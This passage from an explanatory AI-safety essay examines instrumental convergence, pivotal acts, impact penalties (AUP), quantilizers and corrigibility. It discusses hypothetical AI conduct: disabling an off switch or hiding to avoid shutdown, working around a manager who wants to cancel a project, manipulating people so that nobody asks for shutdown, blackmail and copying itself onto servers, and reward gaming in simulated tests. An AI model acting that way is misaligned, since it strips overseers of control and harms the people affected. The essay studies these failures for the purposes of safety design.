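which is nearly 200 times the threshold for the apple. At $w = 0.0001$, an agent buying an apple leaves the off switch alone, with a wide margin. The same agent, with the same weight, chooses the large plan for the hard task. Its behaviour on errands would have given its designers no warning, because on errands it never had much to gain.

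At $w = 0.001$, the agent rejects the large plan and so fails 19 times out of 20. The designers would lose at most half a per cent of an apple by making an apple buyer this cautious, but here they lose 95% of their chance at something they believe the world depends on. That gives them a strong reason to lower the weight.

As with the apple, an agent that cared even slightly about what it disturbed would refuse a catastrophic plan. It would then be back to succeeding 5% of the time, unless another plan worked fairly well and did much less damage.

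### Are most plans for a hard task dangerous?

Several writers argue that such plans are rare. Raemon's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* retells a conversation with John Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the plans that work acquire resources, and that most of those do so in ways hostile to human values. He reasons that "pursue this outcome and gather what you need" is a short instruction, while a full description of what people value is very long, so few plans happen to respect it. Because this argument is about the plans themselves, it applies equally to an AI that acts and to one that only writes plans down.

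Raemon considers an optimist who would have someone read the plans and discard the harmful ones. How well this works depends on how rare harmless plans are. Suppose a plan is harmless only if ten yes-or-no details are all right, and each is right half the time by chance. Then about one plan in 1,000 is harmless. A reader who approves every harmless plan and only 1% of the harmful ones would approve about ten harmful plans for each harmless one, so an approved plan would have about a 9% chance of being harmless. If half of all plans were harmless, that chance would be 99% with the same reader. Wentworth thinks many people picture something like this second case.

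One commenter on the dialogue doubts that there would be a complete plan to read, because each experiment might have many possible results and the plan would need a branch for every one. An AI asked for such a plan might find none, or run out of time and memory. Otherwise, it would have to recommend running a system that reasons as it goes, or ask for new observations and supply one step at a time. In either case, people would have to trust the reasoning behind each step, because they couldn't check the whole plan beforehand. The commenter grants that cancer might be an exception, if an enormous amount of fast trial and error could cure it.

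*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar argument. It considers a plan picked at random from all the plans that anyone could write, with weights that depend on length, given only that the plan would succeed in producing fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. According to the essay, carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone. Success takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. It also becomes more likely if the plan gathers resources and removes threats, and people both use resources and pose a threat. The essay concedes that some successful plans are not dangerous.

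Counting plans avoids one of Thorstad's objections to counting goals. All the plans on the list serve the agent's own goal, so nobody is predicting one agent's behaviour from another's goals. But the plans still need to be weighted by how likely a planner is to choose them, and real planners don't choose at random. A human research team looking for a cancer drug considers a tiny and unrepresentative part of the list. In its essay, MIRI responds with a further claim that current methods are on course to produce AI whose plans resemble random draws more than they resemble the plans of very capable humans. Much of the argument depends on that claim. Someone who thinks that training on human data gives AI systems fairly human habits of planning can accept everything about the list and still expect an ordinary drug trial.

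Barnett and Gillen reach a similar conclusion without counting plans. They define a hard task as one where very few possible sequences of actions succeed, people can specify only the outcome because they don't know the steps, and the obstacles are new and varied. Their examples are projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody could store a response to every obstacle in advance, so an AI that finishes such a project must work out responses as it goes, guided by the outcome. They argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind.

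Much depends on which problems count as the same kind, and that depends on what the agent cares about. An engineer building a rocket may have to switch suppliers because the first one's steel is weak. An agent that cares only about the rocket would treat a manager who wants to cancel the project as one more problem to work around, but an agent that also cares about its manager's authority would see little in common between the two cases. Barnett and Gillen don't rule out such constraints, but they think that simple ones leave loopholes. An AI that must never state a falsehood can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. They also say that AI systems can be both safe and useful on easier work, such as writing relatively simple code.

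### Replacing "cure cancer" with something else

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Richard Ngo tests Wentworth's argument by changing only the task. He replaces "cure cancer" with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers) and founding a billion-dollar company, then a ten-trillion-dollar one. He goes on to taking over the United States, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo grants for the sake of argument that it works for the galaxy. The argument therefore needs to include some fact about curing cancer that makes it one of the dangerous tasks.

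One reply is that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while starting a large company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

| | Little contact with the outside world | Much contact with the outside world |
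|---|---|---|
| Easy for existing methods | Playing chess | Buying an apple |
| Hard | Proving a theorem, copying a strawberry in a sealed room | Founding a huge company, performing a pivotal act |

Another commenter distinguishes companies by whether they have to outwit competitors. A program that trades shares very well might earn a billion dollars without understanding much else. But a firm that sells a real product has to outwit established competitors, and it's a small step from there to realising that one could outwit people in general. On this view, opposition matters more than difficulty, which counts against pivotal acts in particular.

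Others point out that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe every legal move and let the programs choose only from those. A general AI that knew about the world would have more options. As in the fortified order example, it might advise a player to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster realises someone knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

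Ngo agreed that a highly capable agent might do such things, but replied that it would probably misbehave on almost any task, so its behaviour is little evidence of which tasks *require* an agent like that. He was asking about the first AI able to do each task. Evolution shaped humans for pursuits closer to seizing power than to proving theorems, and he thought training could produce the opposite balance, an AI that is much better than people at science and comparatively bad at taking over. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky had broadly accepted a version of this, but replied that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can improve one without getting the other.

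The test seriously weakens any argument that a task is dangerous simply because it is hard. It doesn't show that pivotal acts are safe, and Ngo didn't claim that it did.

### How much power does the task need?

Looking for a weaker AI may be a mistake if the means that make an AI useful are the same ones that make it dangerous. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) argues that they are the same. No method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable task. Even correct arithmetic would score badly on a test that deducted a point for each right answer. General intelligence is possible only because real tasks have many smaller tasks in common, so a skill learned for one helps with others. These shared tasks include gathering and keeping resources, and people want AI systems to be good at them because, for example, an AI that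 can earn money is more useful than one that can't. tailcalled sees the problem as how to direct power-seeking rather than how to prevent it.

Erik Jenner replied in a comment that this doesn't justify unlimited power-seeking. An AI that develops nanotechnology needs laboratories and computers. It could raise its chance of success further by killing everyone who might interfere, but its operators don't need that extra chance. They would want it to let them shut it down, even if the project then failed. Jenner suggested both aligning powerful systems and finding ways to do the same tasks with less power, including what he called "weak-ish pivotal acts".

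His reply depends on there being a plan between the modest ones and the large one, because otherwise no weight makes the agent do the job fairly well without extreme measures. Suppose we add to the table a plan that succeeds 90% of the time and disturbs the world by 100 units. It beats the modest plans as long as $w$ is below 0.0085, and the large plan beats it only if $w$ is below about 0.00011. The designers can get the result they want by setting the weight anywhere between these two values, the higher of which is about 77 times the lower.

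In reply, tailcalled partly agreed but thought that limiting power was a poor way to frame the problem, because it describes a solution only by what is absent, which is often something people want. An AI could also accumulate a lot of infrastructure and still be safe if it never used any of it against the people it was supposed to obey. That seems right, but the difficulty is then making sure that the AI never uses it that way.

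Whether a middle plan exists for a pivotal act is a factual question, and the people who have studied it most closely are pessimistic. Barnett and Gillen know of no way to stop others from releasing a dangerous AI except by using a powerful and aligned one, though they would welcome a counterexample. Yudkowsky accepted some of the tactics that Jenner's approach would call for, such as limiting how much an AI can attend to at once and raising the limit only as far as the task requires, but he did not think such tactics would be enough to make the AI safe. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a follow-up to MIRI's essay by the same author, warns that limiting how hard an AI tries may cripple it or give it a reason to get around the limit. These are informed judgements about acts that nobody has attempted, so they can't show that no mild plan exists.

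### Should anyone try to perform one?

Some critics think nobody should plan a pivotal act, even with an AI that would carry it out as intended. *Pivotal act intentions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what forcible versions would involve. A group might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with campaigns to get them closed down, or threaten them until they stop. The group would need to recruit people willing to be highly adversarial towards the rest of the world. According to the essay, this would likely have many bad consequences long before the group had an AI that could do any of these things.

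This objection is strongest against acts of sabotage. Arbital's definition doesn't require force, and a discovery that everyone welcomed could qualify. But Yudkowsky said that no sufficiently powerful act was politically acceptable, so a group that followed his reasoning would have to expect opposition.

A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* would drop the term. The commenter argues that it divides actions into those that save the world and those that don't, when most useful actions fall somewhere between, and that it encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer. The commenter thinks the term replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. In 2021, Ngo raised a related worry, telling Yudkowsky that the framing "builds in doom by default". He expected early AGI to create great wealth and many scientific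 advances first, in a world that took the technology much more seriously. Yudkowsky thought this phase would probably last less than five years, which would leave little time for small improvements to accumulate.

The hard-task table treats the modest plans' 5% chance of success as fixed, but for a pivotal act that chance depends partly on what other people do. If governments and developers agreed to slow down, a modest plan might succeed 60% of the time. The large plan would then score higher only if $w$ were below 0.0004, and refusing it would lower the chance of success by 40 percentage points instead of 95. A group that openly prepared to disable its rivals would make such an agreement harder to reach, which would make its own large plan look more necessary. Barnett and Gillen would reply that an agreement among most developers isn't enough, because one careless developer could still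 release a misaligned AI by accident.

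## Can the means be limited instead of the goal?

The calculations about apples and hard tasks used invented figures for the disturbance each plan would cause, to find how heavily an agent would have to weigh it. Someone designing a real agent needs a rule for calculating such figures, and the rule has to work for plans that nobody has thought of yet, because those are the ones to worry about.

Designers can subtract an *impact penalty* from an agent's score for changing the world beyond its task. A crude penalty that counts every change would rank raking a gravel path, which moves thousands of stones, as more dangerous than disabling an off switch, which may move only one wire. Designers could weight each change by its importance, but they would need a list of everything that matters, and they are using a penalty because they couldn't write that list.

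### Charging for changes in ability

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents a method called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which measures changes in what the agent is able to do. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The designers' real goal is one of many possible goals, so if an agent stays about as able to pursue a wide assortment of them as it was before, it has probably not interfered with the real one.

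Designers give the agent its main reward function $R$ and a set of auxiliary ones, $R_1$ to $R_n$, which they can generate at random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

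and the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

$\text{Scale}(s)$ is usually the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve after taking no action. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted.

To apply this to the apple, suppose each plan is a single action and there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 50 if the agent does nothing. The single order costs a little money, which lowers the value of one goal to 49, for a scaled penalty of 1/150. The fortified order gives the agent extra computers and a power supply, which raise all three values to 100, for a scaled penalty of 1. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the single order scores about 0.966 and the fortified order about 0.33.

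The fortified order scores worse even though it makes the agent better at everything, because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Acquiring money or computers draws a large penalty because they help with nearly every goal, and nobody has to list power stations or off switches individually.

Turner and colleagues have a good reason to penalise gains as well as losses. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would leave it far more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than being off would, so hiding counts as a gain. A penalty that covered only losses would not apply to hiding.

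### Compared with what?

To measure an agent's impact, designers have to choose a *baseline*, another world to compare with the world as it is. A badly chosen baseline can reward the agent for doing harm.

If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the hands of a clock moving or shops selling their stock. It therefore has a reason to prevent them. In one test by Turner and colleagues, a pallet is moving towards a person, and an agent with this baseline goes out of its way to block the pallet. A much more powerful agent with the same penalty would have a reason to prevent as much change in the world as it could.

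Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, because the clock would have kept moving anyway. But this comparison can encourage an agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to break. A robot rewarded for putting out a warehouse fire would similarly have a reason to relight it.

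*Conservative Agency* uses a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing from now on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it.

This baseline can miss effects that take time to appear. Suppose the agent will be off in two steps unless it disables the switch. It can wait one step and still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly reduces its prospects by this measure. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with future rewards discounted by 0.996 a step, disabling the switch immediately incurs a penalty of 1. If disabling the switch were compared with being off, the penalty would be 250. To fix this, the agent has to look further ahead and compare what happens if it disables the switch and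 then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing throughout. That requires a model of the world good enough to forecast both outcomes.

The 2019 tests took place in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which the agent had at most 20 steps and could use each one to move in one of four directions or stand still. The tests are now dated, but they show clearly what each design choice does.

| Agent | Avoids trapping a crate in a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets the pallet pass |
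|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with stepwise baseline and look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without look-ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP with never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP that charges only for losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The agents in these tests usually had 30 random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough. The method worked even though random goals contain no information about crates or people, which suggests that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. But in a small room, almost every goal depends on being able to move about, so the connection may be much weaker in a city. Turner and colleagues speculate that in larger settings a small set of goals with some relevance to the task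 would work.

How useful the agent is depends on $\lambda$. Reaching the target square ended the episode, and with it any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1 and the net reward was $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished. Designers can start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if useful plans become attractive before harmful ones do, but the hard-task table showed that they may not. AUP also hinders tasks that require new abilities, such as copying a strawberry, because it penalizes the agent for acquiring an ability regardless of how the agent uses it.

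The formula also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is reasonable for a robot in a small room, but a self-driving car on a motorway would need another default, such as pulling over. Recent work has begun to apply the penalty outside gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts $\lambda$ as the agent works.

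### Picking from plans that people would make

An agent with an impact penalty still searches for the highest score, so if the penalty for some destructive plan is too small, the agent is likely to find that plan. A *quantilizer* searches less thoroughly, picking at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of plans instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

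The trusted set is a probability distribution $D$, which might give each plan the probability that a person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold a fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to $D$. It imitates people when $q = 1$, and as $q$ approaches zero it behaves more like an agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan in $D$.

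Discarding the lower-ranked plans makes the remaining ones more likely, but only by a factor of $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan $a$, then

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

for every plan, as Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that plan $a$ does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

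$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The sum on the right is the average harm of the trusted plans, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most that average divided by $q$. Nobody has to know what $h$ is, because the quantilizer never uses it.

Suppose people's plans do an average harm of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. With $q = 0.000001$, the bound is 1,000, which offers no protection because harm can't exceed 1. The bound becomes useless once $q$ falls to 0.001, where it reaches 1.

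The worst case that the bound allows can occur. In a set of 1,000 equally likely plans, one might be a catastrophe with harm 1 and the rest harmless. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer picks from the ten highest-scoring plans. If the catastrophe is one of them, the expected harm is exactly 0.1. With $q = 0.001$, the quantilizer picks the top plan, which might be the catastrophe. If harm were unrelated to the score, the quantilizer would on average do no more harm than people do, whatever the value of $q$. But Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect the catastrophe to score near the top.

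The protection is very good in the apple example. If one shopper in a billion would choose the fortified order, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses it at most one time in ten million. A satisficer is also free to turn itself into a maximiser, whereas MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely hand the job to a maximiser if people rarely would.

Taylor also proved that, if we know only that the trusted plans do little harm on average, no other strategy with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher expected score. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains why some simpler compromises fail. For example, an agent given a bonus for choosing plans that resemble what people do would still settle on a single plan, and if that plan were one of the rare harmful ones, the agent would choose it every time.

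### When the trusted plans aren't enough

Low average harm is not enough for the guarantee to hold when plans can also have hidden benefits. Carey splits a plan's true value into its stated score and a hidden remainder. Suppose the remainder is +100 for half of the trusted plans and −100 for the other half. People who follow these plans do no harm on average, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might keep exactly the bad half. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation is safe. If losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizing offers the best guarantee only when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better.

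Repeated choices weaken the protection as well. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the bound suggests one reason. An agent that makes ten decisions, each from the top tenth, can be up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as a person to follow a particular sequence. Every step might look normal even though the whole plan is something a person would almost never do. Designers could quantilize complete plans instead, but they would then need to know how likely people are to choose each one.

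Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad rewards. In one, a car should cross a finish line but earns points for being far to the right, so a fully optimising agent parks on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earns points for leaning forward, so it falls over. In a pinball game, the agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Quantilizers beat the optimising agents on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation of human players only with the hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$, and slightly worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

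These results are good evidence against optimising a bad reward but much weaker evidence for preferring quantilizers to imitation, partly because there were so few examples. The pinball agents learned from 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was only about four.

Language models make it much easier to generate many samples. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. An answer can win only if it is among the $N$, so its chance of winning is at most $N$ times its ordinary probability. The expected harm is therefore at most $N$ times the average, as it is for a quantilizer with $q = 1/N$. The trusted set here is whatever the language model usually writes, so the bound is low only if those answers do little harm on average.

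Within that limit, best-of-N can still favour answers the reward model overrates. One remedy is to keep the selected answers close to the model's usual ones, much as a quantilizer does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes subtracting points from answers the reward model is uncertain about. This brings back something like a penalty, and it should work best when the overrated answers are unfamiliar. An answer that the reward model confidently overrates could still be selected.

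The loss of usefulness is easiest to see on hard tasks. Suppose a fraction $s$ of people's plans would succeed and the quantilizer can tell which ones. Setting $q = s$ keeps only those plans, and the bound becomes the average harm divided by $s$. In the apple example, $s$ is 0.97 and the bound hardly rises. If only one human plan in a billion would accomplish a pivotal act, $q$ has to be one in a billion, and the bound protects us only if the average harm is even smaller than that. *When to use quantilization* concludes that it is unclear whether any potentially pivotal task could be quantilized. Doing somewhat better than a person would have to be enough for such a task.

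### Caring how the result comes about

Impact penalties and quantilizers restrict an agent's choices without giving it another goal. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes instead proposes an agent that also cares about how it reaches its goal. He starts with Yudkowsky's example of a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, and then another cent to swap it back. This wastes money if the diner cares only about which pizza they end up with, but it makes sense if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. That preference is about what happens along the way, so it can't be described in terms of the final pizza alone.

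Byrnes thinks that *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people switch it off or change its goals, is also a preference of this kind. A corrigible AI doesn't disable its off switch, repairs it if it breaks, and doesn't press it or persuade anyone else to. Researchers have tried to get all this behaviour from a goal that concerns only future states of the world, but Byrnes doubts this can work.

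He sketches an AI that separately rates how well each plan fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that rates well on both. The word "remain" is important because an AI that cared only whether humans *ended up* in control could take power from everyone now and return it much later.

Suppose the agent adds the two ratings together, with a weight $k$ on control. If the single and triple orders get full marks for control and the fortified order gets none, the agent rejects the fortified order for any $k$ above 0.0049. In the hard-task table, the large plan raises the chance of success by about 0.95, so $k$ would have to be above 0.95, nearly as high as the weight on the task itself. Byrnes leaves open how the AI should combine the ratings. Designers could rule out any plan with a low control rating, however valuable the task,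 but this safeguard would depend on the rating being accurate.

That rating would come from a learned concept. Byrnes expects that an AI could learn the idea of people remaining in control from books or videos, as humans do. The concept may break down in unfamiliar cases. For example, if an AI appoints a committee that approves everything the AI does, it is unclear whether humans are still in control. He suggests that the AI could give lower ratings to plans where its concepts stop making sense, or ask someone, but he calls this a hard and open problem.

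He has a better answer to the worry that the AI might rewrite itself to stop caring about control. The AI would judge that plan by its present concerns and rate it very low for control. This answer doesn't cover changes the AI makes by accident.

One commenter objects that an AI could be willing to shut down when asked and still have a reason to make sure that nobody wanted to ask. This would happen if the AI most wanted nobody to press the off switch, would accept a press followed by a shutdown, and least wanted a press that it ignored. People want the AI to shut down if they choose to press the switch, but they also want the choice to be theirs. Byrnes replies that the AI's preferences could also give a lower ranking to any course of events in which it manipulates people.

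The reply depends on distinguishing manipulation from honest advice. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, looks for a definition that separates them and doesn't find one. A plain fact can change what someone wants as much as a trick can. Impact penalties can't separate the two, because both change people's goals, and he thinks AUP doesn't help either. An AI that avoided all influence would be of little use for research, because explaining a new idea requires caring whether the listener understands it.

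He has also become less confident that the two kinds of preference will stay in balance. An AI that wants a result and also respects social norms might reach the result slowly, by shifting the norms. He worries that the desire for the result will eventually win, though he says things might turn out fine. He is describing a hypothetical AI whose motives work somewhat like a human brain's, and he declines to say whether the concern applies to language models. The danger is small for an AI buying apples, because changing a society's norms would do little to help it get them. The danger is more serious when an AI works for years on a project that people might want to stop.

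The 2021 proposal was a sketch with no experimental support. Its main evidence is that people care about both results and conduct and have still invented rocket engines. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than one that also kept humans in control. This is a disadvantage if less careful developers are competing to build the more effective system.

### Fetching cocoa for a cake

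Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, look for restraint in a part of planning that capable agents need anyway. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. The baker has no cocoa and must fetch some without melting the oven, smashing the eggs or spilling the milk. These limits apply even though the instruction "fetch cocoa" doesn't mention them, because the cocoa is for a cake that also needs the oven, eggs and milk.

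Their second example is a chef who wants only the long-term success of a restaurant. When a customer orders a cake, the chef doesn't know what the next customer will order, so it makes sense to protect any ingredient or tool that another dish might need, and to put the eggs back where the other chefs in the kitchen can find them. All the chefs need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef with the cake as a terminal goal might seize these, but one who bakes it for the restaurant's sake leaves them available and may even wipe down a counter for someone else.

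Perhaps an AI could do without a terminal goal. All its goals would be instrumental, like fetching the cocoa, with limits that protect whatever is useful for a wide range of other goals. Wentworth and Lorell hope that such an AI would stay out of the way of most people's plans without needing to know what they were, and would keep its actions predictable and easy to check. Someone who wanted an apple only as one step among many unknown future steps would have a reason to leave the shop, the street and the bank account in good order, which the instruction "own one apple" did not mention.

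A commenter on the essay noticed that the idea resembles AUP, and in 2026 Byrnes grouped it with impact penalties. But AUP penalizes an agent for making other goals easier as well as harder, so it would discourage the chef from wiping down the counter.

Another commenter objects that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal. Any two agents who know they want the same thing have a reason to cooperate, so the kitchen example may not be evidence of anything special about instrumental goals. People and an AI might not share a final goal. The commenter expects that an AI built this way would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and sees no reason it would let anyone else use them.

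The paper's reply is that the chefs only illustrate an idea about subgoals and constraints. Each subgoal comes with constraints that stop it from interfering with other subgoals. If these constraints are roughly the same for any terminal goal, designers could keep them and drop the terminal goal. The AI might still build a great many batteries, but only in ways that didn't interfere with other plans, and it would leave the batteries available for those plans.

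The commenter found this a neat idea but doubted it would work in practice, because constraints are usually "either brittle or crippling". Almost everything an agent does is irreversible in some respect, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid ordinary work, while a loose one would leave loopholes. The commenter would instead give the AI a rough sense of what is normal and have it ask the person in charge about anything unusual, though an AI with only general constraints might have nobody in charge to ask. The authors answered that they didn't expect hard constraints either. They compared the limits to property rights, which might take a similar form for many goals.

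Their reply shows how the limits could exist without a shared end, but it doesn't settle whose goals the limits would protect. One commenter remarks that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Byrnes mentions a more worrying case, in which an AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its factories from rusting. Nearly every human goal needs oxygen, but many possible machine goals do not. If designers derive the limits from all possible goals, the limits may not protect oxygen, and if they derive them from human goals, they have to describe those goals.

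The limits also give little guidance when goals conflict directly. A commenter argues that the reasoning fails for law enforcement and war because their purpose is to obstruct someone else's plans. The reasoning would be similarly hard to apply to a pivotal act that rivals oppose. Such conflicts arise even in a friendly kitchen, where a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops everyone else from cooking.

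Nobody can yet say how much less useful this design would make an AI, because nobody has specified the constraints. Wentworth and Lorell propose working through mathematical problems that break into parts, to see what limits each part places on the others. They also suggest training an AI alongside copies of itself, or other systems, on a wide range of tasks and seeing how it behaves. They report no results from either. The objection about the chefs predicts good behaviour if all the copies have the same goal, so an informative experiment would have to give them different goals.

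## Would a trained AI pursue a narrow goal by every available means?

The apple agent applies a single function, $S$, in every situation, including ones where the best plan involves copying itself onto other people's machines. Developers of modern AI systems train a neural network by rewarding some of its behaviour rather than writing in such a function, and any goals the network acquires are a by-product. The argument about apples therefore needs the further premise that training produces an agent that applies one goal in every situation.

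### Putting a cup on a table

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes the objective that designers select a system for from the goals the system itself has. For example, evolution gave insects the instincts to sustain complex societies, but the insects don't need to understand or want a society. Ngo argues that instrumental convergence is dangerous only if an agent's own goals are large enough to benefit from power and the agent pursues power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. A reader objected in the comments that modest goals seem to be enough to make it dangerous. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI turns the solar system into a computer to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis.

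Ngo replied in a comment that the thought experiment leaves out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it solves a maths problem, and during training it can only think about the problems. It might learn to solve them by any possible means, or to solve them by thinking. He compared this to wanting to put a cup on a table. If he found that he had to bring about world peace first, he would forget about the cup. In his view, goals are made of concepts that come with a context, and it is clear when the context has changed drastically. He gave this, rather than having safe values, as the reason he would give up.

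He also imagined someone who could raise their chance of getting a coffee by 1% by ordering ten. They might decline to save money, which is a competing value like those that make up a positive $w$ in the apple calculation. They might also decline because they are thinking "get a coffee" and not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". In that case, no competing value outweighs the extra 1%, because they weren't trying to maximise the probability.

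A context-bound goal, such as "buy an apple the way people buy apples", therefore narrows the set of plans $\Pi$ as well as $S$. Fixing the amount, time, place and subject matter of the earlier apple goal changed $S$ but not $\Pi$.

Another commenter would have called this a difference in agency rather than goals. Two systems might both want to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one by thinking and the other by first converting the galaxy into a supercomputer. The second considers larger and more sophisticated plans. Which description is right matters because an AI that is modest only because it considers few plans may lose that modesty as it becomes more capable, while an AI whose goal itself covers only ordinary means could remain modest.

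The reader who had raised the Riemann example pointed out that nobody trained humans to launch rockets, so an agent can develop strategies that weren't available in training. Ngo agreed that training might produce either kind of goal. He was unsure which it would produce by default, but he thought the context-bound kind was more natural for tasks such as managing a particular factory.

### Does planning require a fixed goal?

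An agent that reasons from ends to means needs an end, but that end can change from one task to the next. A satnav plans a route to whatever address the driver enters and has no destination of its own. An AI could likewise plan an apple purchase for one person and a holiday for the next without having a goal that governs both, so skill at planning doesn't show that an AI has one terminal goal behind all its tasks.

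Ngo breaks agency into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Here is how they apply to buying an apple.

| Trait | An agent with a lot of it | An agent with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Knows that it can't place an order while switched off | Has a detailed model of shops that leaves out itself |
| Planning | Considers long and unusual plans | Considers only a restricted type of plan |
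| Consequentialism | Judges plans by their outcomes | Follows rules about how to shop |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | Ignores anything beyond the shop and the afternoon |
| Coherence | Commits fully to the plan it judges best | Switches between conflicting aims |
| Flexibility | Finds another way when one fails | Repeats the same steps |

The fortified order requires a good deal of nearly all six traits. Ngo argues that an AI develops agency only if its training selects for it, not simply by becoming intelligent. He could imagine language models learning to answer questions that no human can, yet acquiring none of these traits. But he expected economic pressure to favour the most agentic systems, because they would be the most useful.

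One commenter doubted that a goal-directed agent must have one goal forever. Ngo agreed, but said it needs to keep a goal for more than a few minutes. This is a weak requirement, and a fast enough agent could do a lot of damage pursuing a goal it kept for only an hour.

In a chatroom conversation, Yudkowsky and the writer Scott Alexander discussed a way to recognise consequentialism from behaviour. A blender may be very good at blending apples without having a goal of blending them. Yudkowsky would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, got into the fridge, took some apples and blended them, and did this in several different houses. Such a blender would be reaching the same result from different starting points, which is unlikely unless something is steering it there.

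Yudkowsky thought that, by this standard, GPT-2, an early language model, was probably far less consequentialist than a human. He considered programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, more consequentialist than humans usually are, because they search through possible future moves. But like an ordinary chess engine, AlphaGo plans only within its game. A more dangerous program might lose on purpose so that people would play it more often, or copy itself onto poorly defended servers to win more games, without being trained to do either.

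### Why a learned goal might apply everywhere

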